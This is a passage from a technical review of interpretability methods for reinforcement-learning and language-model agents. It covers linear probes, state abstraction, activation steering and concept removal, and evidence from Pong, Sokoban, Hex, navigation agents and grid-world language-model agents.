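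The third check addresses state abstraction directly. Allchin merged states that had the same optimal value and the same set of best actions at every number of remaining steps, then scored the probes again on the merged states. Merging made the state coarser for 28 automata but changed none of the classifications. Distinctions of this kind, which are irrelevant to control, therefore do not explain why the agents failed the probe. Allchin notes that the merging is cautious and may keep some distinctions that are not needed to choose the best action at a given step.

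This helps to reconcile the automata results with the Pong results. In most of these automata, hardly any states can be merged without harming play, whereas a Pong player can ignore the score and often the absolute height of the ball. Another difference is that an untrained Atari encoder already preserves much of the screen, so training can only keep, sharpen or lose that information. A recurrent agent in a counting task has to build the state from scratch, and it can hardly earn a good return without it.

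Allchin also changed both the tasks and the agents. In a task where the agent must track the remainder on division by five, adding an action that holds the machine in its current state raised the normalised return from 0.50 to 0.89 and the probe's lead from 0.17 to 0.27. In another version, an extra signal revealed the true state on one step in ten, and the agent also learned to predict that signal. The return rose to 0.93 and the probe's lead to 0.47. With the signal but without the prediction loss, the return was 0.90 and the probe's lead was 0.38.

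Allchin tested whether the agents relied on the decoded state by shifting their activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the preferred action changed as the machine's rules predicted. In seven agents trained with an extra prediction loss, the action changed as predicted in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for random shifts of the same size. The agents with planning gaps were less consistent. In a task where the sequence must end in 101, the rate ranged from 4 to 47 per cent across five training runs, and in two of those runs it was no different from the rate for random shifts.

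A small follow-up with language models shows that task performance and probe accuracy can differ widely in a network that does not start from random weights. Allchin trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the remainder-by-seven task. Before any training on the task, a linear probe already identified the state with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, against a chance level of at most 0.20. In one run, the model's return later fell to 0.06 of the optimum, below random play, while the probe still scored 0.78. In another run, two checkpoints reached 0.96 and 0.86 of the optimal return, but the probe scored 1.00 on the first and 0.46 on the second.

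*SkyNet* (2026), which studies a planning agent for a game with hidden cards, also found that extra training objectives can make hidden parts of the game state easier to decode. A linear probe could not usefully predict the hidden cards from the baseline agent's internal state. With the added objectives, R² reached 0.076 for the agent's own hidden cards and 0.168 for the opponent's. A failed linear probe cannot show that the baseline discards this information entirely, although the paper draws that conclusion.

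### Skilled agents whose state is decodable

Several well-known agents encode a good deal of the state of their games. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag in a three-dimensional video game. Each agent sees only its own first-person view, and every game takes place on a new, randomly generated map. The agents beat strong human players.

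Jaderberg and colleagues described the state of the game with 200 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent had the flag and whether it had recently seen its teammate. For each feature, they fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe for two classes, to the agent's internal state. For "both flags are stray", meaning that both had been dropped away from their bases, the probe's AUC was 91 per cent. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random frame with the feature higher than a random frame without it, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The AUC was 70 per cent for a weaker agent trained by playing against itself.

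That comparison links better play with better encoding, but it does not isolate the effect of training as a comparison with an untrained network would. The two agents also differ in design. However, a player usually cannot see both flags at once, so high accuracy on this feature suggests that the agent combined information over time. The order of learning also fits the idea that agents learn from reward to encode what is useful. They first encoded facts about their own base, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging opponents and the teammate's situation.

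The form of the encoding also changed. After about 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate had the flag was spread over many neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron was active if and only if the teammate had it.

Chess gives a different kind of evidence because the network receives the full position as input, and the variables of interest are ones it would have to compute from that position. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) probed AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that human players use. Many could be predicted accurately from the trained network, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. The baseline is the same network earlier in training. Many of the concepts became predictable around the time its knowledge of openings also grew quickly, so the architecture alone does not explain why they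 can be predicted.

A probe can still predict a concept because the concept correlates with something else the network needs. For example, the player with more pieces usually wins, so part of a material probe's accuracy could come from the network's estimate of who is winning.

The best evidence that a skill can require hidden state comes from navigation. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. At each step, an agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to where it started. Agents with memory reached the goal in 95 per cent of attempts in unfamiliar houses, while agents without memory almost always failed. Performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

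The agent has no collision sensor, yet a linear probe on its memory detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98 per cent accuracy. A probe using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers scored 96 per cent. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50 per cent for random guessing. A more informative baseline would be always giving the most common answer, which would score 80 per cent if collisions happened on a fifth of the steps.

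Even so, the result is hard to attribute to the probe alone. An agent can recognise a collision because it tried to move forward and its position changed less than expected. A weighted sum of the recent inputs would not be enough to detect this, because detection involves the distance between two positions, and turning on the spot also leaves the position unchanged. The network must therefore have computed part of the answer. An untrained recurrent network might also compute part of it, but would be unlikely to concentrate the answer in so few numbers.

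The memory also contained maps of the free space in the house, but these tended to omit detours where the agent had wandered into a dead end and backed out. Wijmans and colleagues copied the memory from one agent at the end of its journey into a second agent that had to make the same journey. The second agent did much better than it would have without the copied memory, and typically skipped the first one's detours. This is an example of state abstraction, because the agents kept what helped them reach the goal and dropped much of the rest.

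A variation on the experiment shows that agents can reach the same level of skill with different knowledge. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths and never learned to follow walls. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. An agent that only has to navigate one house does not need a general ability to find walls.

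### Value functions and the number of goals

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) makes the link between varied tasks and richer knowledge more precise by examining when the rules by which an environment changes can be worked out from an agent's action values. In a maze with a single rewarded goal, the best achievable value of a square is γᵈ, where d is the number of steps to the goal and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Squares at the same distance have the same value, so which of them an action leads to cannot be worked out from the values.

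If an agent moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, on an open 10-by-10 grid with the goal in one corner, the 100 squares have only 19 different distances to the goal. The agent could therefore estimate every value correctly without distinguishing squares at the same distance. If it must also estimate values for a second goal in a neighbouring corner, the two distances together identify every square.

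Letcher and colleagues prove general results of this kind. If the environment has finitely many states and no randomness, the values for a single goal are enough for almost every reward function. The maze is one of the exceptions, because its reward is the same everywhere except at the goal. If there is randomness, the values for as many goals as there are states are enough, again for almost every reward function.

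One method extracts the environment's rules from a trained agent's values. An action's value should equal the expected reward at the next state plus the discounted value from there on, so the method searches for a model of the environment that makes this equation hold for all the agent's goals. It was tested on an agent trained to bring the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions. The agent's values were rather inaccurate, with a squared error of 0.57 relative to the normalised scale, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching given joint speeds, although none of the agent's goals had involved speed.

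Across networks of different sizes, agents with higher returns also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. This does not prove that skill depends on the model, because a larger network could improve return and model accuracy separately.

The result also does not contradict the low probe scores in Pong. Letcher and colleagues enter chosen states into the value function and examine the resulting values, whereas a probe has to recover the state from the activations. The theory also does not cover environments where part of the state is hidden, or agents that do not learn action values, such as standard PPO agents. By contrast, the world models that Zhang probed have to predict the next screen, and encoding the ball's position directly helps with that.

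In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested a PPO agent's value estimate in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They edited single items in the agent's observation and recorded how the estimate changed. A player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, so the estimate should be highest when both are present. It was highest in 95.6 per cent of 3,483 situations, compared with the 25 per cent expected if the four combinations of diamond and pickaxe, each present or absent, were ordered at random. For iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7 per cent. The agent valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.3 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

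These tests show that the value estimate responds to the right combinations of diamond and pickaxe, which a probe for either one alone could not show. They cover situations just before the agent collected the item, so they provide less evidence about diamonds that are still far away.

The agent also relied on a shortcut. Crafter rewards each achievement only once per episode, and the agent has no memory, so it used its inventory to estimate how much reward was left. Giving it a late-game inventory lowered this estimate at both an early and a late point of the game in 89.1 per cent of episodes. This shortcut outweighed the rule that collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe. The agent typically assigned a lower value to a situation with stone and the pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe, even though it was collecting stone in every recorded episode at that stage of training.

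## Whether the agent uses what the probe can decode

The score display in Enduro doesn't help steer the car, yet a filter in the trained deep Q-network responded to it. To find out whether trained networks regularly encode such useless information, a researcher needs a task in which a known variable is certainly useless. Ravichander and colleagues built several such tasks from language data.

### Information that the task does not need

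Their networks read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One network trained only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the decision. Another network trained on the same number of pairs (about 70,000) with mixed tenses. A small nonlinear probe then tried to tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing scores 50 per cent. Ravichander and colleagues did the same for singular and plural subjects and objects. These are the probe accuracies, in per cent, for an encoder that averages a recurrent network's states over the sentence:

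| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probe was nearly as accurate when the property could not have helped with the task. Much of its accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, since scores fell by roughly 10 to 20 points when the networks started from random vectors instead. Even then, the probe scored 13 to 19 points above guessing. The comparisons did not include an untrained encoder, so the architecture may explain some of that margin.

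In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random position in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. When they shrank the recurrent state from 600 units to 10, the network did the task equally well, but the probe did worse. A network with spare capacity may therefore keep information simply because nothing in training removes it.

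A researcher could run a similar check in Pong by adding an on-screen lamp that changes colour at random and has no effect on the game. If a probe can decode the lamp's colour from a trained agent's activations, then high accuracy for the ball's position does not by itself show that the agent uses it.

### Removal and steering

A more direct test is to change the activations and watch what the agent does. Removal deletes a variable from the activations. The simplest version uses the weight vector w of a linear probe:

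h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The new vector h′ has no component along w, so this probe now gives the same output on every frame. A new probe may still decode the variable from other directions. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) therefore repeats the step, each time training a new probe on what is left, until no linear probe beats the majority baseline. The paper applied this to BERT and compared how much worse it became at predicting words with the effect of removing an equal number of random directions. A property's probe accuracy did not predict how much removing that property worsened BERT's word predictions.

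Removing information tests whether the agent needs it, as in Harding's use condition. If this does much more harm than removing random directions does, the agent needed the information on those frames. If it does no harm, a back-up mechanism may have compensated.

Steering keeps the variable but changes its encoded value:

h′ = h + αw

Here α sets the strength of the push. Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's predicted moves by editing activations along their "mine" and "yours" directions. Steering tests whether a change along w is sufficient to alter the agent's behaviour, for example whether raising the encoded height of the ball makes the agent move its paddle up. A successful result does not show that the agent ordinarily relies on w, because a large push in many other directions might have the same effect.

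In the agent of Anand and colleagues, the policy layer gives action k the score a_k·h plus a constant. Steering h by adding αw therefore changes that score by α(a_k·w), whatever is on the screen, and a researcher can compute this change from the weights alone. If w were a random direction in 256 dimensions, its cosine similarity with a_k would typically be about 1/√256, or 0.06, in magnitude. The policy layer cannot recover information removed from h, because it has no other source for it. If the information is instead removed from an earlier layer or a recurrent memory, the network may compute it again from other activations or from the next observation.

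### Steering planned routes in Sokoban

The most detailed interventions on a game-playing agent were done in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent agent called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It has three layers, each of which updates three times before every move and keeps 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The agent learned from reward alone and has no built-in model of the game.

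The probes in this study do not predict the current board, which the agent receives as input. They predict two things about the future of each square:

- the direction of the agent's next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The game's memory does not contain these variables, so they are not state variables in the sense used so far. A researcher can label a frame only after the episode has ended, and the labels depend on the policy as well as the board. A good score shows that the activations predict what this agent will do.

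The main probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square being predicted. Each probe chooses among five values, so it has 160 weights and little scope to memorise its 3,000 training episodes. Bush and colleagues found that these probes had far higher macro F1 scores than an observation baseline, which reads the same square of the raw input. Giving the probes a 3-by-3 patch of squares helped the baseline considerably but hardly helped the agent's probes, so the agent seems to store information about each square's future at that square.

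This baseline is easy to beat, because the contents of one square reveal little about where the agent will go. Even an untrained recurrent network might beat it by spreading information between neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues have better evidence that training mattered. They saved the agent after every million steps of early training and fitted new probes to each version. The probe scores rose along with the number of extra levels that the agent could solve if it first stood still for five steps. Standing still gives the network 15 more updates before it acts, and in the fully trained agent the probes' predictions became more accurate over those updates.

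To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route to the boxes. The agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for each square on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent got there. In a second set of levels, they did the same for the route of a box. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over five trained probes and five random ones of similar length:

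| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes outperformed the random vectors in every comparison, but the random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's route. In the third layer, their success rates had a mean of 27.8 per cent and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. With five values, that is possible only if at least one random vector redirected the agent in more than two thirds of the levels. Disturbing every square on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits, success on the agent's route fell sharply. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding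 squares it has marked "never", but the results also fit a general disruption of the short route. The third-layer result for boxes is much clearer, with a success rate of 80.6 per cent for the trained probes and 4.1 per cent for the random vectors.

A third set of levels gives the best evidence that the interventions do more than disrupt the agent. In these 200 levels, a tempting first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. Without extra time to compute, the agent fails all of them. Adding direction vectors at one or two squares often lets it solve them, which disruption alone is unlikely to do.

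The results also depended on the layer. In the second layer, the vector for the agent's step worked very well, but the vector for the box did no better than random vectors. The probes could decode the box's direction about equally well in all three layers, so their scores did not predict where an edit would work.

### Weaker effects in harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design for eight times as long and tested it on hard benchmark levels instead of specially designed ones. They also used a more careful edit. If p is the probe's weight vector for one direction, they look for the smallest change that raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen value α:

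minimise ‖h′ − h‖² subject to h′·p ≥ α

Any movement at right angles to p makes the change larger without raising the score, so the best change lies along p. Adding t times p raises the score by t‖p‖², and the rise needed is α − h·p. The solution is therefore

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

Suppose p = (3, 4), the current score is 5 and α is 30. The score has to rise by 25, which equals ‖p‖², so the edit adds p once. If the score is already above 30, the edit changes nothing. The method of Bush and colleagues would add the full vector in both cases. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the competing directions to zero.

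They report how well each probe predicts its label, and how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended, in per cent:

| Probe | F1 | Effect, average | Effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
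| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

A probe's F1 score is a poor predictor of the size of its effect. The probe for the box's direction scores 14 points higher than the probe for the agent's direction, but its average effect is seven times as large. The probe for the next box scores slightly higher than the one for the agent's direction but has a slightly smaller effect.

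The best-case column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without obviously trapping a box. Taufeeque and colleagues added it because edits often failed when they would have made the agent trap a box against a wall. This is reasonable, but it makes success by chance more likely. An edit that made the agent choose among the four directions at random would succeed 25 per cent of the time on the average measure and 58 per cent of the time with three tries. The results table includes no edits using random directions for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether an effect of 7.1 per cent is more than any similar disturbance would produce.

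The two studies' results on the agent's direction seem to conflict. Edits worked in at least 90 per cent of cases in one study and 7.1 per cent in the other. At least three differences between the studies could contribute to this gap.

Bush and colleagues used levels with two workable routes, whereas in a hard level most alternatives to the agent's chosen move are mistakes. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a simple level with two equally good paths, their edits for the agent's direction did make it follow the path they chose.

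Another difference is that Bush and colleagues edited many squares at every step, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square. Bush and colleagues' success on agent routes fell sharply without the edits along the short route.

The networks and probes also differ. One agent received a symbolic description of the board and the other a small coloured image. The first study's probes read 32 numbers from one layer, and the second's read 192 numbers from all three layers.

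The first two differences probably explain most of the gap, because in each study, changing the levels or edits brought a result closer to the other study's. The 7.1 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores the direction it encodes. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the unedited squares still contained the old plan and contradicted the edit. The agent also replans quickly. In a nearly empty level, it followed an edited box route for the four steps that the edits lasted, then switched to a shorter route as soon as they stopped.

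The network may instead work out the agent's path from the boxes' routes. If so, an edit to the path would disappear at the next update, while an edit to the boxes' routes would also change the path. Taufeeque and colleagues did find that the agent prioritizes the box directions and uses the agent directions as secondary guidance.

### Testing the same concept in play

A researcher can also test for use without changing the activations, by creating situations that the agent can handle only if it acts on the variable. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) combines such tests with probing for an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The agent combines a neural network with a tree search, which tries out possible continuations before each move.

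Hex players recognise certain patterns of pieces, such as the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces through the other. Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each of nine such patterns. The probe had to distinguish boards containing the pattern from boards with the same pieces scattered at random. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but made the patterns meaningless in Hex. They call the difference in accuracy between the original and rearranged boards selectivity, but their control scrambles the input, whereas Hewitt and Liang's randomises the labels.

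The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. On a board with a bridge, the opponent attacks it, and the agent wins only if it replies correctly. By the end of training, linear probes could detect all the helpful patterns, and the agent could use them to win.

The agent did worse with dead cells, which are empty cells that cannot affect the result whoever fills them. It should never waste a move on one, but it did so in about 25 per cent of the tests. The probes were also less accurate for these patterns, but this is weak evidence that the two methods agree. The agent could recognise a dead cell and still fill it, because a wasted move does not reduce its reward if it is already winning.

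The agent's behaviour began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the tree search finds the right replies first and the network learns them later, because it is trained to match the search's choices. Passing a behavioural test therefore does not show that the network encodes the pattern, since the search may find the winning move by trying it out. Also, in every test of a helpful pattern, a player is about to complete a chain, so a single general rule for such positions could cover many patterns.

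Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show a causal link between the representations and the moves. They also did not check whether the agent makes mistakes on the same boards where the probe fails. That check would be an easy next step because it needs no intervention.

### Action values that language-model agents do not act on

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Aghzal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for each decision by language-model agents. They tested three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model moves through a 5-by-5 grid with hidden obstacles and sees only the cells next to it. The prompt lists every cell seen so far.

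A linear probe correctly decoded all 25 cells of the known map in 72 to 80 per cent of cases. Yet the models often went back and forth between the same cells. The 7-billion-parameter model got caught in such a loop in 81 per cent of its episodes and reached the goal in only 13 per cent.

Luo and colleagues then probed for the value of each move, which they defined by the length of the shortest path to the goal from the next cell, treating unseen cells as free. The probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from that point 40 times. The probe was right and the model wrong in 40 to 44 per cent of comparisons, with the reverse in 8 to 13 per cent.

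Some of this imbalance is expected, because the researchers trained the probe on the correct values from 1,200 maps, while the models received no training on the task. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the evaluation the probe computed itself. In the grid, the baseline is the distance to the goal without obstacles, and the probe clearly beats it where a detour is necessary. A stricter observation baseline would fit the same linear probe to a direct encoding of the map, the position and the goal. Without that baseline, the probe scores alone cannot support the conclusion that "the model knows which move is best".

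The interventions help to fill this gap. Pushing the activations along the probe direction had little effect on the models' choices, or an effect only in scattered layers. Luo and colleagues therefore learned a different direction from pairs of matched situations. In the grid, they gave the model the same prompt twice, once with a certain cell marked as free and once with it marked as an obstacle. They recorded the change in activations, Δh, and the change in the probe's estimates for the four moves, Δv, and fitted a matrix B by minimising

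Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

The columns of B describe how the activations change when the values change, while a probe's weights describe how to combine the activations to predict the values. The two directions can differ greatly, much as the forward and reverse R² of Kutluozen and colleagues can.

Edits based on B shifted the models' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Random edits of the same size did not reproduce the pattern, nor did edits based on a version of B without the link between values and activations. Luo and colleagues then used the probe to choose a move and B to push the model towards it. On 100 new maps, success rose from 14 to 30 per cent for the smallest model, from 58 to 64 for the middle one and from 59 to 68 for the largest. The last two gains are only six and nine maps. The controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best-scored valid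 move, which may have contributed to the gains if the unsteered runs lacked this correction. In WebShop, the largest model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

These models could therefore have made better choices by using information that a linear probe found in their activations. An accurate probe for action values does not show that the agent uses those values to choose. Steering along the probe's direction could easily have missed that the information could influence the choice at all.

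### Damage to other information

Removal and steering both depend on the direction the researcher picks, and even an accurate probe can supply a bad one. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe is likely to put weight on features that merely correlate with a property, even when the property's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's directions then deletes other information and leaves traces of the property behind. In the worst case, it destroys everything the network needs for its task.

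The Pong network that contains the paddle's height and a noisy copy of the ball's height illustrates both problems. Suppose that each is stored in one activation. On a good player's frames, the best probe for the ball gave the paddle a weight of 0.68 and the copy only 0.28. Removing this direction mostly removes the paddle. The table shows how well new linear probes would then predict each height on the same player's frames, in R²:

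| What the researcher removes | Ball's height | Paddle's height |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| The probe direction | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| All linear information about the ball | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The direction of a probe fitted with a randomly moving paddle | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After one removal, a new probe still predicts the ball fairly well, but the network has lost more than half of its linear information about the paddle. If the agent then played badly, the researcher could not tell whether the cause was the lost information about the ball or about the paddle.

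The third row corresponds to LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. It calculates, in a single step, the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear probe from beating a constant guess. This leaves no traces for a linear probe to use, but it still damages the other variable, because when two variables are this closely correlated, removing everything that predicts one removes nearly everything about the other.

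The last row shows that it is better to break the correlation before fitting the probe. If the paddle moves at random, the probe gives its height no weight, and removing the probe's direction deletes only the copy of the ball's height. On the good player's frames, a new probe would still score 0.90, but only because the paddle's height predicts the ball's. Removing directions until every probe failed would needlessly delete the paddle's height too.

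The choice of frames used to fit the probe can also reverse the effect of steering. Suppose the policy moves the paddle up when the stored height of the ball exceeds that of the paddle. Adding the first probe's direction, which is meant to raise the stored ball height, raises it by 0.28 but raises the stored paddle height by 0.68. The difference falls by 0.40, and the agent moves its paddle down. The probe fitted on random paddle movement has weights of 0 for the paddle and 0.80 for the ball, so adding its direction moves the paddle up as expected. A researcher could also compare matched pairs of frames, as Luo and colleagues did, in this case by editing the game so that only the ball moves.

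Researchers can detect unintended damage from an edit by comparing it with random removals, as Elazar and colleagues do, or by checking that the outputs of probes for other variables stay nearly the same, as Harding requires.

### Unnatural activations and missing controls

An edit can also produce activations that never occur in play, and the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally works. There were signs of this in both Sokoban studies. In the study by Bush and colleagues, edits succeeded less often when they were too strong, and editing more squares helped at low strengths but hurt at high ones. Taufeeque and colleagues report that large values of α can make the agent act at random.

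The best way to answer this objection is to keep the edit small and test for a specific change in behavior. The minimal edit helps keep the change small, and a researcher can also check that the probe's score after the edit stays within the range found on real frames. The predicted behavior should be specific because random actions can make an agent fail in many ways but seldom lead it to solve a level by one particular route. Copying activations from a real frame avoids unnatural values almost entirely, as when Wijmans and colleagues transferred one navigation agent's memory to another. However, this changes everything in the memory at once, so it cannot show which variable mattered.

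The easiest fault to correct is a missing comparison with random directions. Zhang steered the predictions of IRIS along probe directions but reported no such comparison. In other studies, the comparison has sometimes changed how the steering results should be interpreted. In one of Allchin's tasks, steering did no better than a random direction in two of five training runs, and in Sokoban random vectors changed the agent's route in about 30 per cent of levels. The Sokoban figure is a rough average over five random vectors whose effects varied widely, with a standard error of about 17 percentage points in the third layer. Testing more random vectors would make the average more precise and take little extra work.

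*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Liu and Chen trained a recurrent world model to predict the motion of two colliding objects, then edited its 192-number memory once, as if one object had a different velocity. For 12 steps without new observations, the model's predictions had to follow the path that a simulator gave for the changed velocity. The edit also had to do better than no edit, a random edit and an edit meant for a different target.

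Like Luo and colleagues, Liu and Chen derived their directions from pairs of hidden states, one with the change and one without. Four directions were enough for edits to one component of velocity, and this result held in at least two of three newly trained models. Edits to an object's position failed the specificity tests, even though the model receives positions as input.
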